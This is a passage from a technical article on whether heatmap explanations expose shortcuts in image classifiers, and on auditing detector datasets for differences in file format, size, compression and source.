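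The table shows how closely the maps for tagged pictures resembled a map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Such a map is correct for the model that relies on the tag but wrong for the normal model.

| | Hand X-rays: relies on tag | Hand X-rays: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
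| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the plain gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more cleanly for the model that ignored it. Someone who looked only at the models that relied on the tag would have concluded that all four methods worked. Four years before Clark and colleagues' study, these figures suggested that attribution methods highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model uses it.

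None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Concept activation vectors, which test for a property chosen in advance, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Of the three signals, blur is the most like compression, because it removes fine detail without adding an object.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of the two kinds of model on pictures without any planted signal, since a user unaware of the signal would have only such pictures. They conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the problem. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. To interpret that difference, we would need to know how similar the maps are for two normal models trained from different random starts, because those maps differ too.

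Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median for the faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each type of explanation. The researchers count this as a failure, because a 3 isn't a rejection. But people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave the normal model a median of 4, so these explanations did lower their opinion of the faulty one. Among those who had been warned, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

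*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied the same year with a way to rate how well any type of explanation reveals unknown shortcuts, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for this. That is compatible with the earlier results, which covered a limited set of methods.

Before explaining the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training one that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it. For a detector of generated pictures, the feature could be a JPEG quality factor tied to randomly assigned labels. Clark and colleagues' results suggest also training a second model on the same pictures, with compression unrelated to the label. If the explanation maps look the same for both models, a map that looks right for the first is weak evidence that the method found the feature.

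## Comparing explanations across retrained models and architectures

A researcher who lacks the control over the training data needed to plant a feature can still retrain the model, or train a network of a different design on the same data, and compare the heatmaps. If ten models predict equally well but their heatmaps highlight ten different parts of the same picture, one model's accuracy is not evidence that its heatmap highlights the right cue, because the other nine are just as accurate. In 2001, Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

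### What a disagreement counts against

If two detectors of generated pictures are both 95% accurate, but one relies on faces and the other on compression, their heatmaps should differ. Each heatmap can still be faithful to its own model. The disagreement undermines a broader claim, such as "faces reveal that a picture is generated" or "people judge by the faces", if the only evidence is that an accurate model highlights faces.

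Agreement between explanations doesn't establish the broader claim either. Models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments suggest that maps can agree simply because an image contains something conspicuous.

If two models give the same output for every possible image, disagreement between their explanations counts against the explanation method. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) proves that token decoding can produce different explanations for two such models. Token decoding applies a vision transformer's final classification layer to each patch's token, as if it were the summary token, and maps the resulting class scores.

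The proof uses a toy transformer. Suppose a patch provides evidence $s$ for the class. Its token can store $s/\alpha$ if the next step multiplies by $\alpha$ when it passes the evidence to the summary token. An object patch with $s=2$ decodes as 2 if $\alpha=1$ and as −2 if $\alpha=-1$, but the summary token receives 2 in both cases. If the background stays at 0, one map highlights the object and the other highlights the background. The two models give the same output however the picture is edited, so the maps can't both be right about which patches raise the output.

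Schaffer and colleagues also decoded real models and counted how often the object's patches scored higher on average than the background's. All 25 classifiers were accurate, but this happened in more than two thirds of pictures for 19 of them and in less than one third for four others. The rate was 98.4% for one standard transformer, ViT-B/16, and 6.4% for a version of it trained with a different optimisation method. For CLIP and 25 similar models that match pictures to text, the rate was below 23% in every case. In small synthetic experiments, changing only the random seed could reverse whether the object or the background scored higher. These results cover token decoding, and they leave gradient methods such as Grad-CAM for future work.

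### Predicting how authentic a picture looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether heatmaps could reveal the cues people use when they judge whether a picture looks natural or AI-generated. They used AIGCIQA2023, a set of 2,400 pictures from six image generators, and removed 1,033 whose prompts asked for unrealistic content such as illustrations, leaving 1,367. Every picture was generated, so the models had to predict people's impressions rather than detect fakes. Twenty-five people had rated each picture's authenticity and, separately, its quality.

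The study used six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which had learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Re Depaolini and Hasson left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a small prediction network, or head, on top. For each network, they trained ten heads with different random starting weights and different divisions of the data.

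Even a perfect model couldn't match the ratings exactly, because the average of 25 opinions still contains noise. The highest correlation that a model could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, they randomly split the raters into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' average ratings, and repeated this 20 times. The correlation was about 0.50, so roughly half of the variation in each group's averages was noise. Doubling the number of raters halves the noise, which raises the share of real variation, called the reliability, from 1/(1 + 1) to 1/(1 + 0.5). This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The correlation between an average rating and the underlying true score is the square root of the reliability:

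$$\rho=\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{2\times0.50}{1+0.50}\approx0.67,\qquad \text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\rho}\approx0.82$$

The best networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, reached average correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, a little under 80% of the ceiling. By squared correlation, DenseNet161 accounted for about 40% of the variation in the ratings, out of the 67% that was predictable. About two fifths of the predictable variation may therefore depend on cues that the model doesn't use and that even a faithful heatmap of it couldn't show.

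The ceiling for a single trained model is lower still, because retraining changes its predictions. Re Depaolini and Hasson estimate it as the square root of the product of human reliability and the average correlation between variants. For Barlow Twins, this gives $\sqrt{0.67\times0.91}\approx0.78$.

### A confound that cannot be switched off

Rated quality correlates 0.84 with rated authenticity, so a model could predict authenticity well by responding only to quality. A tester can add or remove a watermark, but there is no obvious way to change how good a picture looks and leave its apparent authenticity alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson used partial correlation instead. In effect, this fits one straight line that predicts the authenticity ratings from quality and another that predicts the model's scores from quality, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With $A$ for rated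 authenticity, $\hat A$ for the model's prediction and $Q$ for rated quality:

$$r_{A\hat A\mid Q}=\frac{r_{A\hat A}-r_{AQ}\,r_{\hat AQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{\hat AQ}^2)}}$$

For Barlow Twins and VGG16, the published correlations give

$$\frac{0.62-0.84\times0.60}{\sqrt{(1-0.84^2)(1-0.60^2)}}\approx0.27,\qquad \frac{0.54-0.84\times0.61}{\sqrt{(1-0.84^2)(1-0.61^2)}}\approx0.06$$

| | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Reported partial correlation |
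|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The reported values are averages over ten variants, so they may differ from values calculated from the average correlations. The figure of 0.84 is also for the whole set of pictures, while the models' correlations come from the test pictures. Small differences matter because the numerator is a small gap between two larger numbers.

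Both VGG networks were trained on authenticity ratings but predicted quality ratings better, and their scores added almost no information about authenticity beyond what the quality ratings gave. EfficientNetB3 had the lowest correlation with authenticity and DenseNet161 the highest, but EfficientNetB3 had the higher partial correlation of the two.

The positive values are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Those tests treat the ten variants as ten observations, so they measure how much the result changes with retraining, not how much it would change with other pictures. With 137 test pictures, a partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the values for ResNet152 and DenseNet161 are less than two standard errors above zero.

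Partial correlation also assumes that the relationships are linear and that the confound is well measured. If authenticity rose steeply with quality and then levelled off, a linear adjustment would not remove all of quality's influence. The quality ratings have a reliability of only 0.76, so controlling for them may not fully control for true quality, and a model that tracked only quality could still have a positive partial correlation.

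Another error may work in the opposite direction. If the noise in the two ratings were independent, their correlation could not exceed about $\sqrt{0.76\times0.67}=0.71$, but it is 0.84. This is probably because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who disliked a picture marked it down on both. This shared noise makes the formula subtract too much. Since every network was compared with the same ratings, the difference between Barlow Twins and the VGGs is more trustworthy than any single value.

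A model can use the same cues as people and still have a low partial correlation. For example, a badly drawn hand can make a picture look both poor and artificial. A model that responds to such hands is using a real cue, but the calculation removes most of that cue's contribution because it affects the ratings of both quality and artificiality.

### The same network again, and a different network

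Re Depaolini and Hasson made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and multi-scale pixel masking. They compared the Grad-CAM and LIME maps across the ten variants of each network. The table shows the average correlation between two maps of the same picture, and the overlap between their highest-ranked 5% of pixels (the shared area divided by the combined area). Two random selections of 5% would have an overlap of about 0.03. The last column gives the fit of LIME's formula.

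| | Grad-CAM: correlation | Grad-CAM: overlap | LIME: correlation | LIME: R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

To compare different networks, they averaged each network's ten maps of a picture and correlated the averages. Agreement was much weaker. It was low to moderate with Grad-CAM, where the two VGGs differed from the other four networks, and low with LIME. With pixel masking, for which they used one variant of each network, it was near zero except between the two VGGs, where it was 0.35. These correlations are averages across pictures, and for some pictures even the masking maps from different networks correlated above 0.5.

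Freezing the networks made high agreement within each one easier to achieve, because all ten variants had the same feature maps for a given picture and retraining could change only how Grad-CAM weighted them. A correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that the retrained heads used similar information from the same features, but not that a network trained from scratch would learn those features again.

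Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth maps also inflate the correlations, because they can't show fine disagreements. Overlap is a stricter measure and separates DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 from the rest more clearly. Smoothness should also help different networks agree, which makes their weak agreement more striking. The correlation between maps of two unrelated pictures is a useful baseline for either comparison, since maps that always favour the centre will agree whatever the pictures contain.

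The near-zero agreement between networks' masking maps is the hardest result to interpret, though it sounds like the strongest. Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't measure how well masking maps agree between retrained versions of the same network, because masking one picture for all 60 variants takes about two hours. That agreement sets a noise ceiling, as it does for ratings. If retraining a network changed its masking map completely, two different networks could hardly agree. The LIME evidence is better here, because LIME's maps were similar after retraining and still differed between networks. Its weakness is that LIME's formula missed, on average, 40% to 56% of the variation in the scores.

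The networks also differed in accuracy, and preparing them for the explanation maps changed it further. Before making the maps, Re Depaolini and Hasson deleted feature maps from one layer of each network, one at a time, for as long as each deletion reduced the error on the test pictures. This removed between 8% and 41% of the feature maps and raised the correlation for Barlow Twins from 0.62 to 0.80. Because the networks were tuned to the same pictures that the maps explain, the 0.80 doesn't show how accurate the network would be on new pictures. The other results are still useful for the comparison. DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and the two VGGs ended up with similar correlations, between 0.61 and 0.65, yet the VGGs' Grad-CAM maps differed from those of the other two.

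The models were also not significantly more accurate on pictures whose maps changed little between variants. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, the maps were more consistent for pictures that people found more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25. The researchers suggest that authentic-looking pictures contain cues that models learn reliably across training runs.

### Averaging the models

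Networks that disagree can be combined. Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants gave a correlation of 0.73 on separate test pictures, compared with 0.64 for the best single network. The networks' errors partly cancelled out, as they tend to when models differ. For this experiment, the deletions were chosen on validation pictures to keep the test fair.

The average is itself a model, and masking can explain it, but this takes several hours per picture. LIME was a poor substitute because, although it reproduced the average's scores fairly well (R-squared of 0.6 to 0.7), its maps correlated only 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson show examples in which the average's masking map separates parts of the picture that raise the predicted authenticity from parts that lower it. These maps may look more sensible, but the gain in accuracy doesn't show that people use the same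 parts. Showing that would require evidence from people, and even asking them to mark the areas that look authentic assumes that the cues have a location.

### Networks trained from scratch

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in which all the weights could change, unlike the frozen networks. They trained a small convolutional network 100 times under each of several conditions, varying the starting weights, the order of the training pictures, the random switching-off of units during training (dropout), or all three. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, average accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.8%. But for up to half of the test pictures, at least two of the near-best models chose different classes.

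They then took pairs of models that chose the same class for a picture and compared the pixels that each of four attribution methods ranked highest. These pixels still differed between models. Changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of the pictures, although the difference was small for image data. Overlap barely changed when they tightened the definition of "equally accurate" from within 3 percentage points of the best model to within 0.1, so small gaps in accuracy probably don't explain the disagreement. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two models work differently, because the attribution methods also add variation.

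Explanations of larger networks also differ in location. Kelly and colleagues compared the small sets of pixels that were enough for each model to recognise a picture. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For pairs of the best models from five architectures, the average coefficient was between 0.14 and 0.30. Some of this reflects size, because a set that covers 5% of the picture can't overlap well with one that covers 23%, even if it lies entirely inside it. But EVA Giant, ConvNeXt and ViT Large had similar accuracy, between 89.4% and 90%, and the average for any two of them was still only 0.25 to 0.30. For EVA Giant and ConvNeXt, whose sets each covered about 5% or 6% of the picture, random placement would give about 0.06.

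These models may have more in common than the overlap suggests, because the comparison used only each model's highest-ranked sufficient set of pixels, and a model may have others. One could test this directly by giving one model the pixels that were sufficient for another and checking whether it still recognises the image. If it does, both models can use the same evidence even though their maps differ.

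The choice of explanation method can reverse a comparison between architectures. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a study of medical images, InceptionV3's maps were more stable than DenseNet201's under LayerCAM (overlaps of 0.78 and 0.70), but DenseNet201's were clearly more stable under Grad-CAM++. Because the ranking differed even between these two methods related to Grad-CAM, a claim that a network has stable explanations should specify the method.

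Medical images sometimes come with an outside reference, such as an expert's outline of a tumour. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared explanation maps from brain-scan classifiers with such outlines. The tumour covered 1.6% of the scan on average, and maps from Grad-CAM and related methods placed between 0.25 and 6.2 times as much of their total attribution inside the tumour as an evenly spread map would. Three transformer-based models placed 33% to 42% of their Grad-CAM total in the outer 10% of the scan. If that means a frame one tenth of the scan's width on every side, the frame covers 36% of the area, so these shares are close to an even spread and don't indicate special attention to the border. A map that misses the tumour is poor evidence about the disease, but it may correctly show that the model relies on something else.

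### Separating the model's variation from the method's

LIME hides regions at random, so two LIME maps can differ even for the same trained model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses two sets of runs on tabular data to separate variation caused by the explainer's randomness from variation caused by retraining. One set retrains the model with a new random seed each time and keeps the explainer's seed fixed. The other keeps one trained model and changes only the explainer's seed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and changing the explainer's seed caused more on the larger ones.

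The same procedure works for images. If two LIME maps of one model have a correlation of only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between two architectures is little evidence that they use different parts of the picture. Using more random masks or averaging several LIME runs before the comparison will reduce the variation that comes from LIME itself.

Measures that pool many images may be more stable across training runs than single attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for shortcuts by correlating the attributions of differently trained models. When it retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 with new seeds, the ordinary and partial correlations stayed stable, although attribution maps can vary between runs.

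## Checking the dataset for differences in size, compression and source

Models trained on the same pictures can all learn the same shortcut, and comparing their heatmaps won't expose it. An audit of the dataset may expose it by looking for file properties that differ between the classes. This search needs neither the model nor a heatmap. The auditor tabulates the file properties by class, measures how strongly each one is associated with the label, trains a classifier on those properties alone, and compares its score with the image model's.

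### Tabulating the properties

The training data and the test data each need their own table. A model learns a shortcut from an imbalance in the training data, and the shortcut then raises its score on a test set with the same imbalance.

| Property | Where to find it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| File format | The first bytes of the file | The extension can be wrong |
| JPEG quality factor | The quantisation tables, which list the step sizes used for rounding | Files store these tables, not a quality number, and programs number quality differently |
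| Chroma subsampling | The file header | Some programs change it along with the quality |
| Width, height, aspect ratio | The file header | Averages and wide bins can hide a fixed size |
| Camera metadata | Exif tags, which can record the camera, lens settings and exposure | Missing tags are informative too |
| Source | Documentation, web addresses, file names | One class may come from a single website or hospital |

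Checking only one or two of these properties is risky, because classes that match in compression can still differ in size. Chameleon is a set of 14,863 real and 11,170 generated pictures from the web, which researchers use as a hard, realistic test for detectors. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that both classes are mostly JPEG files at quality 75, and that the format and quantisation table together give an AUROC of only 0.535, where 0.5 is guessing. But every real picture is exactly 500 pixels wide and only one generated picture is, so classifying by that width alone gives the wrong answer for just one of the 26,033 pictures.

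Files listed under the same format can also differ in compression. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a test set of real faces from the FFHQ collection and generated faces from StyleGAN, all stored as JPEGs. In the first 250 files of each class, all the real faces shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared a different one, so the header was enough to separate them.

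### Measuring the association

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical properties are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. With $O_{ij}$ for the number of pictures in row $i$ and column $j$ of a table, and $E_{ij}$ for the number expected if the two properties were unrelated (row total times column total, divided by $n$):

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

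Here $n$ is the number of pictures, and the table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns. Suppose 80% of the real pictures are JPEGs but only 20% of the generated ones are:

| | JPEG | PNG |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 80 | 20 |
| Generated | 20 | 80 |

If there were no association, each cell would hold 50 pictures. Each count differs from that by 30, so $\chi^2=4\times30^2/50=72$ and $V=\sqrt{72/200}=0.6$. Guessing "real" for every JPEG would be right 80% of the time. Clark and colleagues' confounded watermark, which appears on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, has the same V.

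Values for large datasets with many classes look much smaller. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) treated each combination of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling as a category and measured its association with the semantic label. They found a V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard set of a thousand everyday categories, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. They say the values themselves are hard to interpret and rely only on the comparison between the two datasets.

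In one of their experiments, they assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, gave that setting to a share $p$ of the class's pictures, and gave the rest random settings. V was roughly equal to $p$, and the algebra gives exactly $p$ if the classes are spread evenly over the settings. So a V of 0.047 means the association is about as strong as if one picture in twenty were tied to its class's setting and the rest were random.

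Part of even that small value may be due to chance. When two properties are unrelated, V averages about $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$, where $k$ is the larger of the two numbers of categories and $n$ is the number of pictures. This chance level is 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 classes. If the published values are uncorrected, subtracting the squares of these chance levels leaves about 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association. An auditor can estimate the chance level for any dataset by shuffling the labels and computing V again.

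The same caution applies to camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions of about 40 million web pictures with Exif tags into 6,238 topics. Pictures about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as one would expect when photographers stand at the edge of a pitch. In a random sample of 6.4 million pictures, V between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity was 0.255. This value is not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures, because four settings can combine in many ways and rare combinations push V up.

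### Training a classifier on the properties alone

V is calculated for one property at a time, or for one combination chosen in advance. A classifier trained on the whole table can find combinations by itself. It should be able to learn rules such as "exactly 500 pixels wide", so a decision tree is suitable but a weighted sum of width and height isn't. The auditor should test the classifier on files it wasn't trained on.

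*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Compression-History Forgery Screening* (Mandala, 2026) tested whether file properties alone can separate the 7,491 authentic photographs in CASIA v2.0 from the 5,123 edited ones. About 60% of the edited photographs are TIFF files, and none of the authentic ones are. Classifying the photographs only by whether they are TIFFs gives an AUROC of 0.80, and using all the file properties together gives 0.92. Mandala's own method, which uses only the pixels, reached 0.97 on the same files, so the file properties alone achieve about nine tenths of its improvement over guessing.

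The method reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the JPEG files alone, so it doesn't need the difference between TIFF and JPEG. This doesn't prove that it responds to the edited regions, because editing and saving a JPEG compresses the whole picture a second time, while an authentic picture may have been compressed only once. When every picture in the full collection was first saved at quality 75, the AUROC fell to 0.84. This confirms that the method depends on compression history, but it doesn't show whether the method detects the history of the inserted region or of the whole file. Comparing the quantisation tables of the authentic and edited JPEGs would help to distinguish these two explanations.

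### What the comparison licenses

If image size, compression and source alone predict the label as well as the image model does, the model's test score doesn't show whether it learned the intended feature or a shortcut, because either could produce the same accuracy.

If the properties predict the label no better than chance, they can't account for the model's success on that dataset, at least in any combination the classifier could find. The model may still have learned a shortcut from different training data, but that shortcut wouldn't help it on this test.

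An association in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but results from detectors show that a model won't necessarily learn it. Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, trained five detectors, each on photographs and the output of one generator or family of generators. The photographs were JPEGs. For three of the detectors, the generated pictures were PNGs, so V between format and label was 1. If these three had mainly learned to recognise JPEG compression, they should have detected other generators' PNGs and missed their JPEGs.

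These three detectors caught PNG and JPEG pictures at almost the same rate when the pictures came from generators they weren't trained on. The published results average 48.5% for PNG and 48.7% for JPEG. Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues also call the effect of format inconclusive. These averages could hide a modest effect, because there are only six combinations of detector and generator for each format and the generators differ in age and style, but compression can't have been the main factor in the verdicts.

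An audit can also show that an earlier result has two explanations. The detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* did well on the faces with different quantisation tables, where one had an AUROC of 0.996, but failed on a second set made of screenshots. The failure could mean that the detectors don't transfer to new kinds of picture. It could also come from the loss of a compression cue, because the screenshots had all been rescaled and recompressed in the same way, which removed the difference in compression. *Fusion Under Component Failure* concludes that both explanations fit the failure equally well, and that it can't determine how much of the 0.996 came from signs of generation.

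### GenImage

GenImage is the most thoroughly audited of the datasets for training detectors. Its real pictures come from ImageNet. Its generated ones come from eight generators, seven of them diffusion models, prompted with ImageNet's categories so that the subjects match. Grommelt and colleagues found that the real pictures are JPEGs in many sizes, mostly at quality 96, while the generated ones are PNGs in four sizes, all square. Format therefore predicts the label perfectly across the whole dataset (V = 1).

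Because the pictures differ in size, a detector that scales them all to 224 by 224 pixels resizes them by different amounts. The table gives the scaling factor for each side and, for detectors that crop a 224 by 224 pixel square instead, how much of the picture the crop contains.

| Side in pixels | Pictures | Scaling factor | Area inside a 224-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | Midjourney | 0.22 | 5% |
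| 512 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 0.44 | 19% |
| 450 | Typical real picture | 0.50 | 25% |
| 256 | ADM, GLIDE, VQDM | 0.88 | 77% |
| 128 | BigGAN | 1.75 | Smaller than the crop |

At a factor of 0.50, each new pixel replaces about four old ones. Detail one pixel wide disappears, and detail two pixels wide becomes the finest in the picture. A typical real photograph looks crisp at 224 pixels because its visible detail was coarser before resizing.

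At a scale of 0.88, eight old pixels become seven new ones. Some new pixels fall almost exactly on an old one and keep its value, while others fall halfway between two and take roughly their average. Sharpness therefore varies slightly across the picture in a pattern that repeats every seven pixels. At a scale of 1.75, four old pixels become seven. Resizing computes the extra pixels from their neighbours, so the picture contains almost none of the fine detail a 224-pixel picture can hold.

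The pattern repeats every seven pixels for all the generated sizes because they are powers of two and 224 is 7 × 32. The ratio always reduces to seven new pixels for every 4, 8, 16 or 32 old ones. For a side of 450 the pattern repeats only every 112 pixels, and for a side of 375 it never repeats within the picture. A resized picture can therefore carry a sign of its original size even when no header records that size any longer. The effect is faint when the picture shrinks a lot, and only an experiment could show whether a detector uses it.

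Resizing leaves two further traces in the real pictures. Halving a picture's width and height also halves the spacing of its JPEG grid, from eight pixels to about four. The second trace appears because many photographs aren't square. Squeezing a 500 by 375 pixel photograph into a square multiplies its width by 0.45 and its height by 0.60, so it loses more detail horizontally than vertically, while a square generated picture loses the same amount in both directions.

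Cropping avoids the interpolation but, as Grommelt and colleagues point out, leaves a difference in object size. A crop from a Midjourney picture might contain an eye, while one from a GLIDE picture might contain most of a dog.

A detector could use these differences, and Grommelt and colleagues showed that detectors trained on GenImage do respond to both compression and size.

### The same imbalance in other datasets

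Grommelt and colleagues' list of six datasets also covers sizes and sources. It includes GenImage, the set published with the detector DIRE, and earlier collections by the groups of Sheng-Yu Wang, David Epstein, Jonas Ricker and Utkarsh Ojha.

| Dataset | Size of real pictures | Size of generated pictures | Source of real pictures | What the generators learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Many | 128, 256, 512, 1024 | ImageNet | LAION, ImageNet, unknown |
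| Wang | Many, resized to 256 | 256 | LSUN, ImageNet, CelebA, COCO | The same pictures |
| DIRE | Many | 256, 512, 1024 | LSUN, CelebA-HQ, ImageNet | LSUN, ImageNet, unknown |
| Epstein | Many | 256, 512, 1024 | LAION | LSUN, ImageNet, LAION, unknown |
| Ricker | Resized to 256 | 256 | LSUN bedrooms | LSUN bedrooms |
| Ojha | Many | 256 | ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet, unknown |

In two of the sets, the real pictures were resized to 256 pixels, while the generators produced theirs at that size, with no resizing. An audit of width and height would not detect this difference, because the real and generated pictures have the same dimensions.

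*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still has this imbalance in its main experiments, which follow DIRE in using JPEGs for the real pictures and PNGs for the generated ones. It then retrains its detector on PNGs only and reports consistently high performance on PNG files and on copies saved at qualities 95 and 75. This is good evidence that the method can work without the difference in format. It is weaker evidence about the detector in the main experiments, which may have learned to use that difference.

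The imbalance can distort results even when the detector was not trained on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined methods that score a picture by how well a pretrained network can reconstruct it. On GenImage, the AUROC of one version rose by 0.022 after compression to quality 50, as though compression helped. The real pictures were already JPEGs, so further compression affected them less than the generated pictures, which were PNGs. Saving all the pictures at quality 95 first halved the rise to 0.011, and pictures from BigGAN accounted for almost all of the remainder.

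### What an audit misses

A file's header describes only how the file was last saved, so a PNG can contain an image that was previously compressed as a JPEG. Synthbuster, a test set with a thousand images from each of nine generators, consists entirely of PNG files, and Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues list it as PNG in their table of formats. But Ricker and colleagues excluded its Adobe Firefly images because they were JPEGs that had been re-saved as PNGs.

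Pandey kept the Firefly pictures. According to the dataset's documentation, which Pandey cites, none of the generated pictures was compressed. Pandey tests whether a picture barely changes when it passes through an autoencoder again, which would suggest that the autoencoder had produced it. With each of eight autoencoders, this test identified at most 8.5% of the Firefly pictures. Firefly may use a different design, which Adobe hasn't published. The JPEG compression could also have disturbed the trace an autoencoder leaves, since resizing pictures and then saving them as JPEGs lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points.

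An auditor can look for this hidden history by saving the picture at many JPEG qualities and measuring how much the pixels change each time. For most pictures, the change shrinks steadily as the quality rises. A PNG that was once a JPEG at quality 80 hardly changes when saved at 80 again, because its coefficients are already multiples of the step sizes used at that quality, so the curve of change against quality dips there. The dip disappears if someone has cropped or resized the picture in the meantime, because the JPEG blocks no longer line up. Mandala's method uses the same measurement at seven qualities to look for edits.

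Double compression can survive an attempt to fix the imbalance. Suppose a researcher saves all the pictures at the same quality. Every header is now identical and V is 0, but the real pictures have been through JPEG twice and the generated ones once. Take a coefficient that the first save rounded to a multiple of 10 and the second to a multiple of 7:

| After the first save | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
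|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second save | 0 | 7 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 63 | 70 |

The values 14, 35 and 56 never occur, though they would in a picture compressed once with a step of 7. Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to adding random JPEG compression during training, which compresses the real pictures again and the generated ones for the first time. The objection also applies to Pandey's tests on GenImage, which save every picture at quality 95 so that the label can't be inferred from the format. This removes the difference in format, but the label might still be inferred from the number of times a picture has been saved.

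Orientation is easy to overlook because a picture's pixels may be stored at a different rotation from the one displayed. A camera held upright often stores the picture sideways, with an Exif tag in the header that specifies how to rotate it for viewing. If a script deletes the tag, the picture stays on its side. Benedikt Lorch and Rainer Böhme, cited by Ricker and colleagues, showed in 2024 that landscape or portrait orientation can strongly affect forensic programs, including detectors of generated pictures.

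A table of file properties also omits the content of the images. GenImage matches subjects by using ImageNet's categories as prompts, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to tell LAION's style from ImageNet's. They add that some generators deliberately mark their output, which would be another difference unrelated to how real the picture looks. An auditor can look for differences in subject by adding captions or object labels to the inputs of the properties-only classifier. Differences in style are harder to check, because any measure of style that works on pixels may also pick up traces of processing.

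### Hospitals as sources

In medical data, the source is often the most important column. Hospitals use different machines and settings, put different marks on their scans, and treat different patients. Even within one hospital, patients too ill to go to the X-ray department are usually scanned in bed with a portable machine, so the look of a portable scan can indicate severe illness, apart from anything visible in the lungs.

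Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example of a shortcut. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the scans showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A properties-only classifier with one property, the hospital, already does well on the two combined. Of the scans with pneumonia, about 92% came from Mount Sinai, and of those without it, about 20%. For a yes-or-no property, AUROC is

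$$\frac{1+0.92-0.20}{2}=0.86$$

which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues report for sorting by hospital.

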